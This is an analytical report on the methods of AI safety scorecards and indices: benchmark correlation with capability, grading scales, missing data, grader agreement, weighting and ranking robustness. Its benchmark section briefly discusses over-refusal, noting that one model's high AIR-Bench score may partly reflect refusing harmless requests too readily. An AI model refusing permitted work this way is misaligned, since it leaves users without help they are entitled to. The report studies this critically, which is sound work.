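FLI defends its use of the CAIS tests by arguing that their results do not automatically improve as models become more capable. The argument comes from Ren and colleagues, who suspected that many supposed safety benchmarks mainly measure capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), they compared dozens of models' results on safety benchmarks with the models' general capabilities. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety.

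To run this kind of test, a researcher needs one capability score per model. Suppose each model has taken several tests of knowledge and reasoning. The researcher puts the results on a common scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. A standard technique called principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the results that spreads the models out the most:

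capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

The weighted sum w₁z₁ + … + wₖzₖ works as a general measure of a model's capability because models that do well on one capability test usually do well on the others. Here z₁ to zₖ are the model's rescaled results on k tests, and w₁ to wₖ are weights whose squares add up to 1.

Next, the researcher checks whether a safety benchmark ranks the models in the same order as the capability score. One common measure is the rank correlation

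ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if they are opposite. Take five models that rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability. If they rank 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 on a safety benchmark, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 0.9. If they rank 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, the sum is 14 and ρ is 0.3. A developer could expect to raise its score on the first benchmark just by training a more capable model, and the gain would say little about its safety work.

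*Safetywashing* found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability and with the amount of computing used in training. To address this, it proposed defining AI safety, as a field of machine learning research, by goals that researchers can separate empirically from general progress in capability.

That definition is open to dispute. If more capable models also give fewer false answers, their users are better off whatever the cause, so a buyer may want to know the score even if it doesn't reflect the developer's care. A high correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark measures capability. Rich companies' models might come first in both rankings because those companies can afford both stronger models and larger safety teams. A low correlation isn't enough to make a benchmark good either, since a test with random scores would have a correlation near zero.

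For some dangers, the right indicator is capability itself. Scale AI recently released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, developed with a US government centre for AI standards. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, about 30 leading models were right roughly half the time, and the best about 67%. A higher score means a more useful chemistry assistant and possibly a more dangerous one, so a correlation between DualChem scores and capability would be a warning rather than a defect in the test.

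The Future of Life Institute may also be too confident that the CAIS tests avoid the problem. One of the six is the confidence test on Humanity's Last Exam. A model that claims to be 90% sure of every answer but gets only 20% right has an error of 70 points. If a later version makes the same claim and gets 60% right, its error falls to 30 points. Its risk score improves because it knows more, even though its developer has done nothing about its overconfidence. A correlation that was low among 2024 models could easily be high among their successors, so FLI would need to repeat the check with each edition.

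A single correlation can also hide differences within a benchmark, because some of its questions may depend on capability much more than others. *BenchMIRT*, which the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in September 2026, estimates which capabilities each question measures, so that researchers can build smaller tests whose results are easier to interpret.

AILuminate's results are weak evidence against a simple link between capability and safety scores. Google's Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model, received a Very Good in English, while the far more capable GPT-4o received a Good. This is only one pair of models, but a model doesn't need to be very capable to refuse an obviously harmful request.

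### Benchmarks in FLI's Current Harms domain

Besides HELM Safety and the CAIS tests, the Future of Life Institute draws on AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that break laws or company policies, and TrustLLM, which combines measures of truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness. The July 2026 results were:

| Company | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS (lower is safer) | Current Harms grade |
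|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 | B- |
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 | C |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 | C- |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 | D- |
| Meta | – | – | – | – | D- |
| xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 | F |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 | F |

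At least one of these figures is wrong. Google DeepMind's AIR-Bench average is listed as 0.77, but its scores in the four categories range from 0.81 to 0.85, and an average can't be lower than every score in it. Its HELM Safety average of 0.87 is also doubtful. Google DeepMind's model scored 0.00 on one of the five tests there, BBQ, a multiple-choice test for social bias. Including that score would make its average 0.70, seventh of the eight models, so 0.87 is correct only if someone left BBQ out. Both of these Google DeepMind averages are identical to xAI's, so a copying error is also possible.

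Leaving out the zero on BBQ might be sensible. The benchmark offers three answers to each question, so a model that guessed would get about a third right, and a zero suggests that the scoring program couldn't read the format of the answers. But Mistral's model scored 0.14, also well below guessing, and its average of 0.67 includes BBQ. Without BBQ, Mistral's average would be 0.81, about the same as DeepSeek's and Z.ai's.

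The benchmarks also give conflicting results for the same behaviour. Z.ai's model came first on AIR-Bench by refusing 94% of requests, but it refused only 2% of the hazardous questions on the CAIS virology test. This is probably because AIR-Bench's requests are plainly improper, while a dangerous question about viruses can look like ordinary laboratory work. Similarly, DualChem found that models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

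AIR-Bench would also give a perfect score to a model that refused everything. HELM Safety partly guards against this with XSTest, which penalises a model for refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. Z.ai's model had the lowest XSTest score, 0.46, so some of its AIR-Bench score may come from refusing too readily. HELM Safety uses two AI judges for four of its five tests, including XSTest, and one of the judges is OpenAI's GPT-4o. AILuminate combines several judges, partly because a single judge might favour its own developer's models.

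FLI's reviewers considered more than benchmark results. xAI matched Google DeepMind on three benchmarks and beat it on the fourth, yet xAI got an F and Google DeepMind a C. The reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to create sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs. Tests of written answers wouldn't detect such misuse. The reviewers graded Meta without any benchmark results.

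Many such gaps support the reviewer's criticism that the domain is unrepresentative of current harm. Families have sued OpenAI over suicides that they say followed conversations with ChatGPT. AILuminate, for example, judges one answer to one prompt, so it can't detect a danger that builds up over weeks. The Future of Life Institute has since reduced its reliance on benchmarks somewhat. Benchmarks were four of the seven Current Harms indicators in its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and are now four of nine, after it added indicators for major incidents and military use.

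Incident records include harms that no benchmark tests, but they are biased against widely used products. If two chatbots are equally dangerous and one has a hundred times as many users, it will cause about a hundred times as many incidents, and journalists will probably report on it more. To compare the companies fairly, FLI would need to know how many people use each product and how they use it, but companies rarely disclose this in enough detail.

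## Turning evidence into scores

A company's whistleblowing policy may run to several pages, and a scorecard maker has to reduce it to a point, a percentage or part of a letter grade. The result depends on the scale, on how the maker scores a company that has published nothing, and on who reads the evidence. A change in any of these can move a company up or down the ranking even if it treats its staff the same way as before.

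### One practice on three scales

FMTI scores each of its 100 indicators yes or no. One indicator gives a company a point for disclosing a whistleblower protection policy. As worded, it gives the same point whether the policy forbids retaliation or never mentions it. Partial disclosure can also get no credit. Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI the point for its AI bug bounty but gave Anthropic none, because Anthropic had not disclosed key terms of its own bounty. Anthropic therefore scored the same on that indicator as a company with no bounty.

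SaferAI grades each criterion in seven steps, which Stelling and colleagues define in words:

| Score | How the framework treats the criterion |
|---|---|
| 0% | Does not mention it |
| 10% | Barely acknowledges it, with almost no detail |
| 25% | Addresses part of it, with sparse detail |
| 50% | Has a structured approach, with important gaps |
| 75% | Covers it in substantial detail, with minor gaps |
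| 90% | Covers it comprehensively, including unusual cases |
| 100% | Meets the highest possible standard |

The steps are smaller near the ends of the scale because Stelling and colleagues think that distinguishing no mention from a bare mention takes more precision than judging the middle. They acknowledge that the line between 25% and 50% isn't always sharp. Their full definitions refer to how complete or mature a company's implementation appears, although the graders read only the frameworks and couldn't observe implementation.

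Averaging the steps treats them as real quantities. Suppose one company scores 50%, 0% and 0% on three equally weighted criteria, and another scores 25%, 10% and 10%. The first is ahead, by 17% to 15%. If SaferAI had spaced its seven steps evenly, the same judgments would put the second company ahead, by 22% to 17%.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asks its reviewers for one letter per domain. Whistleblowing accounts for three of the four indicators in Governance & Accountability, but a reader can't tell how much it contributed to the letter. For five companies, that letter can be set beside SaferAI's score for "speak-up culture", its criterion on whether staff can safely report concerns:

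| Company | SaferAI, speak-up culture | FLI, Governance & Accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | B |
| xAI | 75% | F |
| OpenAI | 25% | C |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | C- |
| Meta | 10% or less | D+ |

xAI is far ahead of OpenAI in one column and far behind it in the other. SaferAI credited xAI for a promise in its framework to protect whistleblowers, including those who warn government agencies of imminent threats to the public. OpenAI's framework mentions a whistleblowing policy but does not commit to non-retaliation. FLI's reviewers also considered policies outside the frameworks and each company's record, and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy while xAI had not. Under FMTI's question, a company in OpenAI's position would presumably earn the full point.

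Letter grades also lose information through rounding. FLI's published overall grades fit a rule of rounding down, in which a company gets a letter only if its score reaches that letter's value. Anthropic's 2.66 is just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-, so it has a C+. If FLI had rounded to the nearest letter, Anthropic would have a B-, and xAI (0.65) and DeepSeek (0.47) would each have a D- instead of an F. FLI highlights that three companies fail, one each from the United States, China and Europe, but only Mistral would fail under nearest-letter rounding.

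### When a company has published nothing

A company that says nothing about a practice may not follow it, or may follow it without saying so. FMTI and SaferAI both score silence as zero. This rule suits FMTI because it measures disclosure. Stelling and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that their criteria cover things a company ought to document publicly. FLI lets its reviewers decide how to treat silence, and admits that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice.

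Since 2025, a company that can't provide the information FMTI asks for can still earn the point by disclosing that it lacks the information and naming whoever holds it, such as the cloud provider that trained its model. This is fair to a company that doesn't know, but it means that a company can get a full score even when facts are missing. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, got all five points for usage data, although Wan and colleagues report that no company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its main model.

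The AI Pluralism Index reports more than one treatment of silence. Mushkani (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, designed it to measure how far the people affected by AI can shape its development and use. Each indicator gets a score from 0 to 1, or "unknown" if there is no evidence. For each of four domains, the index then calculates two scores:

known-only score = sum of known scores / number of indicators with a known score

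evidence score = sum of known scores / number of all indicators

The evidence score treats every unknown as zero. It equals the known-only score multiplied by coverage, the share of indicators for which there is evidence. An upper bound treats every unknown as 1. Take two invented companies and a domain with ten indicators:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators with evidence | 4 | 9 |
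| Sum of known scores | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Known-only score | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Evidence score | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Upper bound | 0.95 | 0.65 |

Company A scores higher than Company B if items a company doesn't disclose are treated as unknown, but lower if they are counted as zero. A's true score could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.95, which includes B's entire range, so the evidence doesn't show which company is better.

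Mushkani recommends the evidence score, with a minimum level of coverage, for buyers and safety-critical uses, and the known-only score, with the full range, for research. The evidence score also creates better incentives, because publishing never lowers a company's score. Under a known-only score, a company could raise its average by publishing only what it does well. The drawback of the evidence score is that a careful but secretive company looks the same as a careless one.

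A range can be too wide to support any ranking. In the index's pilot, OpenAI had a known-only score of 0.32 with about 40% coverage, and Anthropic had 0.20 with about 28%. If coverage was similar across the four domains, OpenAI's range runs from about 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's from about 0.06 to 0.78, so OpenAI's lead on the known-only score means very little.

Even the known-only score depends on what graders record when they find no evidence. Under the index's general marking guide, graders give a zero when they find "no verifiable artifact", but they might also write "unknown" in that situation. Only the zero counts in the known-only average, so the difference between the two scores depends on which mark graders tend to choose.

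### Documents, surveys and AI searches

Most of the evidence in these scorecards comes from documents that companies publish about themselves. FLI also uses news reports, which sometimes reveal practices a company has kept quiet. FLI can't verify individual company claims and says it has to assume official reports are truthful.

A survey can collect facts that no document contains. On 20 April 2026, FLI sent the nine companies 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing. Two questions covered financial and governance ties, and commercial dependence, between a company and the outsiders who test its models. The answers would help a reviewer judge how independent those tests are. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai responded.

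Those five companies also took the top five places in the index, averaging 1.83 against 0.58 for the other four. xAI had answered in earlier editions but not in this one, and it fell from fourth to seventh. The survey can't explain all of this, since reviewers had plenty of other reasons to mark xAI down. But a company that answers satisfies the indicator for answering and also gives reviewers more to credit.

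FMTI asks companies for a full report covering all 100 indicators. Seven companies wrote one in 2025. They had four weeks, with up to two more on request. FMTI publishes the reports, so anyone can check or dispute them. It also gave companies a template that included example answers. The template made answers easier to compare, but it also showed companies how to write for the graders. Wan and colleagues note that almost every IBM answer follows the example's format.

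For six companies that didn't write reports, the FMTI team searched public sources both by hand and with an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. On average, the agent found information the team had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information the team had found on eight. It did best on how companies distribute and monitor their models, where the facts are scattered over many pages. It added almost nothing on training data and computing, which require close reading of a few long documents.

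The people mostly erred by missing evidence, while the agent also returned material that only looked relevant, so the team reviewed everything the agent found. If a scorecard scores missing evidence as zero, a company can lose a point it has earned because nobody found the relevant fact. Without the agent, the people would have missed something on about one indicator in eight, although not every find would have changed a score. Reviewing the agent's results removes irrelevant material, but it can't recover facts that both the agent and the people missed.

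### Why companies that write their own reports score higher

The seven companies that wrote their own FMTI reports averaged 54 points, and the six whose reports the team wrote averaged 25. Wan and colleagues give two explanations. Companies can include previously unpublished facts in their own reports, such as an organisation chart. Companies willing to write a report may also be more open anyway.

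The first explanation has good support. On 59% of the indicators about data, computing and other inputs, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. The same was true of 17% of the indicators about the model itself and 22% of those about its release and use. This is roughly what one would expect if companies were revealing facts that outsiders couldn't find.

To test the second explanation, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only through something already public, such as open weights or released code. Writing a report couldn't help much on these, yet the companies that wrote their own averaged 4.6 points, compared with 3.5 for the others. All 13 companies met two of the six indicators by publishing terms of use and a change log. On the remaining four, the averages were 2.6 and 1.5, so the companies without their own reports earned only 58%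 as much as those with them. That is fairly close to the 46% they earned on the whole index, which suggests that existing openness explains a good part of the gap, though this is only a rough check with four indicators and 13 companies.

Writing a report also doesn't guarantee a high score. Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta all wrote one, but scored lower than Anthropic, which got 46 points without one. Anthropic did, however, engage extensively with the team after seeing its first scores.

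Whether the gap is a flaw depends on what the scorecard is meant to measure. A company that reveals new facts in an FMTI report has become more transparent, so it deserves the points. In a safety scorecard, the same effort may show only that the company has staff available to fill in forms. FLI's reviewers would have to separate the practices a survey answer reveals from the company's willingness to answer.

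### Graders and how far they agree

If two competent graders give different scores for the same evidence, part of the score comes from the grader. A rubric, a written guide to what earns each score, is supposed to reduce these differences. A company could once earn an FMTI point for any clear description of what its model can do, so "text generation" might have been enough. Since 2025, it has had to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

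Two members of the FMTI team independently scored all 1,300 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4%, up from about 85% in both earlier editions, and settled the other 138 by discussion. Disputed indicators averaged more than ten per company, and only 11 points separate OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic, so how the team settled the disputes could have affected the order of those four.

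Raw agreement flatters graders, because two people who answered at random would often agree by luck. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases the graders agree on, and pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance. FMTI's graders awarded about 31% of the points before companies responded to their scores. Two people who each said yes at random 31% of the time would agree in 0.31² + 0.69², or 57%, of cases. Kappa is then (0.894 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or about 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The scorers of the White House commitments agreed on 75.6% of cases and awarded about 53% of the points, which gives a kappa of about 0.5, so their indicators evidently left much more to judgment.

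SaferAI's procedure doesn't produce a comparable figure. One researcher scored three of its four areas, another scored risk governance, and two more reviewed all the scores until few disagreements remained. Reviewers who can see a score are likely to be drawn towards it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who score independently. Risk governance is also harder to compare with the other areas because it had a different scorer. The best scores in risk governance were much higher than the best scores in the other areas, and a more generous scorer could be part of the reason, although the typical company did about as well there as on risk treatment.

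FLI relies more on its reviewers' expertise than on a detailed rubric. The seven reviewers received the evidence and the grading scales on 3 June 2026. The scales describe absolute standards, so in principle every company could get an A or an F. Each reviewer graded only the domains close to their expertise and could add a short justification. FLI acknowledges a tension between letting experts decide what matters and keeping them consistent with one another.

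Averaging the grades hides how far the reviewers disagreed. Seven Cs average 2.0, and so do three As, one C and three Fs. In the first case the reviewers agree that the company is mediocre, while in the second they disagree sharply about what good practice is. Because individual grades are confidential, readers can't tell whether a company's C reflects agreement or disagreement.

Small differences between reviewers can also change a company's letter grade. OpenAI's 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+, the grade it had in the previous edition. If all seven reviewers graded every domain, replacing one of them with someone 0.14 points stricter would account for that shortfall, and 0.14 is less than half the distance between a C+ and a C. One panel member was new in this edition, and readers can't tell whether his arrival affected the grade.

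Confidentiality may make reviewers franker, because companies can't trace a bad grade to them. FLI could keep that benefit and still publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain, without saying who gave them, or a measure of agreement such as Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha suits letter grades better than kappa because it can count a B and an F as a larger disagreement than a B and a B-, and it allows for reviewers who skip some domains.

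## Weighting the indicators and testing the ranking

Once graders have scored the evidence, the publisher has to decide how much each score counts. Most scorecards that end in one figure use some form of weighted average:

overall score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are a company's scores on n indicators, and w₁ to wₙ are weights that add up to 1. Suppose a company scores 80 on an indicator with a weight of 0.25 and 40 on one with a weight of 0.75. Its overall score is 50. If the publisher swaps the two weights, the score rises to 70, although the company has done nothing differently.

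### Weights that come from the grouping

When a publisher averages within domains and then across them, as FLI does, the grouping sets the weights. With D equal domains and n equal indicators in a domain, each of those indicators carries 1/(D × n) of the total. FLI's six domains would give these weights:

| FLI domain | Indicators | Weight of each indicator if domains count equally | Weight of the domain if all 37 indicators counted equally |
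|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | 2.8% | 16% |
| Current Harms | 9 | 1.9% | 24% |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 4.2% | 11% |
| Existential Safety | 4 | 4.2% | 11% |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | 4.2% | 11% |
| Information Sharing | 10 | 1.7% | 27% |

The last column shows what would happen if FLI added up its indicators, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index does. A plain sum weights every indicator equally, so a topic gains weight whenever the publisher adds an indicator about it. Averaging the domains instead gives each domain a equal share of the total, so a new indicator takes weight from the others in its domain. When FLI added two indicators to Current Harms in 2026, the combined weight of that domain's four benchmark indicators would have fallen from 9.5% of the total to 7.4%, even if nobody intended that.

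These percentages assume equal weights within domains, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) leaves those weights to each reviewer. A reviewer can therefore mark a company down heavily for one serious failure, as happened to xAI over sexualised images. But a reviewer can also weight the same indicator differently for different companies. One of the new indicators covers military use of AI. According to FLI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on such use, and xAI and Mistral were seeking defence work, but reviewers explicitly weighed the matter only for Anthropic. The indicator may therefore have lowered Anthropic's grade without affecting the others. Anthropic still got the best grade in the domain, but a fixed weight would have prevented this inconsistency.

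### Stated weights and the reasons for them

SaferAI gives each of its four areas a quarter of the total. Within each area, Stelling and colleagues weight the criteria by their own judgment of how important each is for managing risk. Where a company can reach the same goal in two ways, SaferAI takes the higher of the two scores instead of averaging them. For example, a company that has outsiders evaluate its models rigorously can get full marks without doing equally rigorous evaluations itself.

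The equal quarters decide who comes first. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34% to 33% overall, but each company leads in two areas:

| SaferAI area | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% |

If SaferAI lowered the weight of governance from 25% to below about 19% and split the rest equally, OpenAI would come first. Someone who thinks promises about audits and boards matter less than a clear account of the risks could easily choose such a weight.

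Stein-Perlman weights the categories in AI Lab Watch, and the criteria within them, by their current importance. Such weights go out of date as the technology changes, and he no longer updates his. Planning for the early arrival of dangerous capabilities counts for only 6% of the total, and someone who thinks those capabilities have since arrived might want to raise that weight. Google DeepMind scored 26% for planning and Anthropic 14%, but Stelling and colleagues put Google DeepMind's overall AI Lab Watch score at 20% and Anthropic's at 27%. If the other categories kept their relative weights, planning would have to count for about 40% of the total before Google DeepMind overtook Anthropic, so this change would probably not affect first place.

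The fullest explanation of weights comes from an index of countries, the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 135 countries and jurisdictions. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) states that the index does not directly assess the conduct of AI companies. A separate paper, *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), sets out the methodology. The index has five equally weighted dimensions, such as Trust and Safety, and each is scored on three "pillars": government policy (60%), the engagement of civil society (10%) and enabling conditions such as the rule of law (30%).

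For the first edition, the index's core team had each participant divide 100 points among the pillars according to their relevance to responsible AI, their relevance to policy and the quality of the data. Government frameworks and actions received 80% of the weight and non-state actors 20%. In the second edition, Adeleke and colleagues kept the idea that governments matter most and adapted the numbers to a new structure. They gave civil society a low weight because it affects formal policy only indirectly and because the data on it vary more in availability and comparability.

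These reasons are quite different. Giving poor data a low weight limits the damage from errors, but it doesn't mean the subject is unimportant. Adeleke and colleagues hope to raise the weight of civil society as the data improve, which could change a country's score between editions without any change in the country. A reader who took the 10% as a judgment of what civil society is worth would misread part of the reasoning behind it.

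Even with stated weights, the grouping gives some indicators weights that nobody would be likely to choose. The policy part of Trust and Safety has four indicators, so the one covering policies on AI safety and security has a weight of 0.2 × 0.6 × 1/4, or 3%. The enabling conditions for Ethics and Sustainability have only two indicators, the rule of law and the share of electricity from low-carbon sources, so each has a weight of 0.2 × 0.3 × 1/2, also 3%. A country's share of low-carbon electricity therefore counts as much as its policies on AI safety and security. Cybersecurity, which shares its group with four other indicators, has a weight of 1.2%.

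### Why a weight is not the same as influence

Suppose a teacher averages two exams equally. Everyone scores between 60 and 62 on the first, and scores on the second range from 20 to 95. The second exam settles almost the whole class ranking, despite carrying half the weight. An indicator's influence on a ranking depends on how much scores differ on it, as well as on its weight. It also depends on whether the indicator tends to agree with the others. One way to measure this is the share of the differences in overall scores that comes from an indicator:

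share of indicator i = wᵢ × sᵢ × rᵢ / s

Here sᵢ is the standard deviation of the scores on indicator i, s is the standard deviation of the overall scores, and rᵢ is the correlation between the indicator scores and the overall scores. The indicators' shares add up to 1.

When the formula is applied to the letter grades in FLI's July 2026 edition, Governance & Accountability accounts for about 20% of the differences between companies, Current Harms for 15% and Existential Safety for only 11%, although each domain has a weight of 16.7%. These figures are approximate because letter grades are less precise than the underlying scores. Existential Safety has little influence because six of the nine companies got an F and none did better than a D+, so dropping it would probably change companies' scores more than their ranks. Current Harms has less influence than most domains partly because companies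 that do well in it often do poorly in the others. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, for example, did better than Meta in Current Harms but worse in almost every other domain.

The method of putting indicators on a common scale can also change their influence. For most enabling conditions in the Global Index on Responsible AI, the worst country gets 0 and the best gets 100, however close together they are. For policy indicators, a country gets 100 only if it earns all 22 possible points. If few countries come near that maximum, policy scores will be bunched together, and policy may have less influence than its 60% weight suggests.

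Overlap between indicators is a separate problem. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) examines the Global AI Index, in which the media company Tortoise ranks 62 countries by AI capacity. Tortoise combines seven criteria in a weighted sum and gives research the highest weight, 26%. Research correlates at 0.86 with commercial ventures, 0.85 with development and 0.76 with talent. These four criteria together carry 79% of the weight, so a country that is strong in whatever they have in common gets credit for it several times.

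Campello and colleagues argue that Tortoise should have penalised research for its overlap instead of giving it the largest weight. They did this with a Choquet integral, an aggregation method that can give a second criterion less than full credit when it largely repeats the first. With Tortoise's own weights, one version of the method swapped Canada with South Korea and Israel with Germany in the ranking.

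However, two indicators can be correlated without measuring the same thing. Companies with good whistleblowing policies may also test their models thoroughly because the same careful people insist on both. Each practice would still protect the public in its own way, so a publisher that discounted one of the indicators would understate the difference between careful and careless companies. A discount makes more sense when two indicators rest on the same fact, such as a company's membership of an industry forum. A publisher can use correlations to find possible duplicates, but someone still has to read the indicators to confirm them.

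Some publishers accept a known overlap to keep their method simple. Adeleke and colleagues found that their indicator on fairness and non-discrimination had a correlation of 0.93 with its dimension, compared with 0.70 for the one on environmental impact. They considered giving fairness less weight and the environment more, but kept equal weights because these were simpler and easier to communicate.

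### Whether a strength can make up for a failure

In a weighted average, a company can offset a low score on any indicator with high enough scores on others. If publishing information and controlling models have equal weight, a company that scores 90 on the first and 10 on the second gets the same 50 as one that scores 50 on both. Whether that is acceptable depends on the subject. A laptop buyer might reasonably accept a worse screen for a better battery, but publishing information does little to protect anyone from a model that its developer can't control.

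A geometric mean reduces this trade-off by multiplying the scores instead of adding them:

geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

With a geometric mean, the company with scores of 90 and 10 gets 30, while the one with two scores of 50 still gets 50. A single zero makes the whole result zero, which can be too harsh. If FLI used this method and counted every F as 0, the six companies that failed Existential Safety would all score zero, and Meta would tie with Mistral. The top three would stay in the same order.

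When Adeleke and colleagues test geometric means, they soften this effect by adding 50 to each pillar score before taking the mean and subtracting 50 from the result. Scores of 90 and 10 then give about 42, which is closer to the ordinary average of 50 than to the unadjusted geometric mean of 30. The choice of 50 is a judgment, since a larger number would bring the result closer to the ordinary average.

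A publisher could also set a minimum standard, for example by capping each company's overall grade at its worst domain grade. Under that rule, Anthropic and OpenAI would each get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. Good marks elsewhere could then no longer offset a serious failure. But the overall grade would depend heavily on the accuracy of one domain grade, which might come from only a few reviewers, and it would not distinguish a company with one F from a company with five.

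The Global Index on Responsible AI calculates an average and then applies a penalty. If researchers document that a government has deployed an AI system posing an unacceptable risk to rights or democracy, the country's final score falls by 4%. The reduction rises to 7% for two such systems, 9% for three and 10% for four or more. The penalty affects 35 of the 135 countries. Adeleke and colleagues intend it to stop good performance elsewhere from fully offsetting misuse, but it does so only weakly. A country with a score of 80 and four such systems would end up with 72, still ahead of a country with 70 and none. Each additional system also adds less to the penalty, and systems beyond the fourth add nothing.

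### Testing a ranking against other choices

A publisher can test which results depend on the chosen weights, though no calculation can prove that the weights are correct. The standard guide to building indices is a 2008 handbook from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. According to Campello and colleagues, its ten steps include weighting the indicators, aggregating them, and checking how robust the final ranking is. The Commission also recommends such checks in its guidance on regulation, and asks for ethical, scientific or legal reasons for the choice of weights.

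In practice, a publisher would:

1. List the choices that someone could reasonably have made differently, such as the weights, the method of averaging and the treatment of missing data.
2. Write down the defensible alternatives for each choice.
3. Recalculate the ranking for every combination of alternatives.
4. Report the range of ranks that each company gets.
5. Identify the choices that move the ranks most.

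The later steps mean little unless the publisher does the first two honestly. If it lists only alternatives that resemble its own method, every rank will look secure. The choices also interact, so changing them one at a time can miss combinations that would change the ranking.

A test of this kind on the Global Index on Responsible AI used an adapted version of a Joint Research Centre tool. It combined seven ways of putting indicators on a common scale with three sets of weights (the index's own, equal and random) and two kinds of mean, for 42 versions in total. Another five methods used only the order of countries. Among the versions closest to the index's own method, about a third of countries moved by five places or fewer, and 35% moved by more than ten.

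The ranks were more stable at the top and bottom than in the middle. Norway came first in every version that counted towards its published range. The United States, officially 27th, ranged from 21st to 33rd. China's official rank of 42nd was close to the best in its range, which ran from 40th to 72nd. South Africa's official rank of 77th was close to the worst in its range, which ran from 48th to 79th. The organisation that publishes the index is based in South Africa, so its choices did not favour its own country.

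In the same test, changing the common scale made little difference to the ranking as long as the index kept an ordinary average. Equal weights changed countries' ranks more, because they raise civil society from 10% to a third and cut policy from 60% to a third. Geometric means changed ranks the most, since many countries have zeros on some indicators. When the team left out one indicator at a time, removing low-carbon electricity caused the largest combined shift in ranks, 34 places across all countries, which was more than removing any indicator about AI itself.

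However, the published ranges leave out the geometric means. They come from 15 versions that all use an ordinary average, and the team then dropped each country's highest and lowest ranks. Adeleke and colleagues explain that using only ordinary averages keeps the ranges consistent with their chosen method and makes them easier to interpret, but it also removes the alternative that changed the ranking most. The ranges are useful to a reader who accepts that a strength can offset a failure, but otherwise they are too narrow.

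Adeleke and colleagues call the audit independent. In the main report, Adams and colleagues thank Daniela Benavente for a statistical review of the index. She is also one of the methodology's seven authors, so if her review was the audit, it was not fully independent. However, the team has published its data and scoring script, so anyone with the necessary skills could repeat the test.

### Drawing weights at random

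Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis covers far more of the possible weights than a test with three sets. A computer draws a set of weights at random, calculates the ranking, and repeats this, usually thousands of times. For each company or country, the rank acceptability index is the share of draws in which it takes a particular rank. The pairwise winning index is the share of draws in which one company ranks above another. A company's lead hardly depends on the weights if it comes first in 95% of draws, but if it comes first in only 30%, its lead is probably due to the publisher's choice of weights.

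The draws can also reflect partial agreement. People may agree that testing matters more than public statements but not on whether it matters twice or five times as much. The computer can then keep only the draws that give testing more weight than public statements.

Campello and colleagues did this for Tortoise's 2023 index, first with unrestricted weights and then with weights that kept Tortoise's order of importance. They turned each set of results into a new ranking by placing one country above another if it scored higher in more than half of the draws.

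| Country | Tortoise's rank | Unrestricted random weights | Random weights in Tortoise's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Canada | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| South Korea | 6 | 4 | 9 |

The ranks of the United States and China are secure, and Singapore's is nearly so, since it lost third place only in one variant that corrected for overlap. The United Kingdom keeps fourth place if we accept Tortoise's order of importance, but loses it if we allow that all the criteria might matter equally. South Korea rises under one of these assumptions and falls under the other. It also moved ahead of Canada after a very small change in the weights, when Campello and colleagues raised infrastructure from 0.11 to 0.12 and lowered the operating environment from 0.06 to 0.05.

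Campello and colleagues present their own rankings as more robust than Tortoise's because theirs are closer on average to the rankings in the simulation. That result is almost guaranteed, since they built their rankings from the same simulation. It shows that their rankings summarise the simulated rankings well, but not that they give a better picture of which countries lead in AI.

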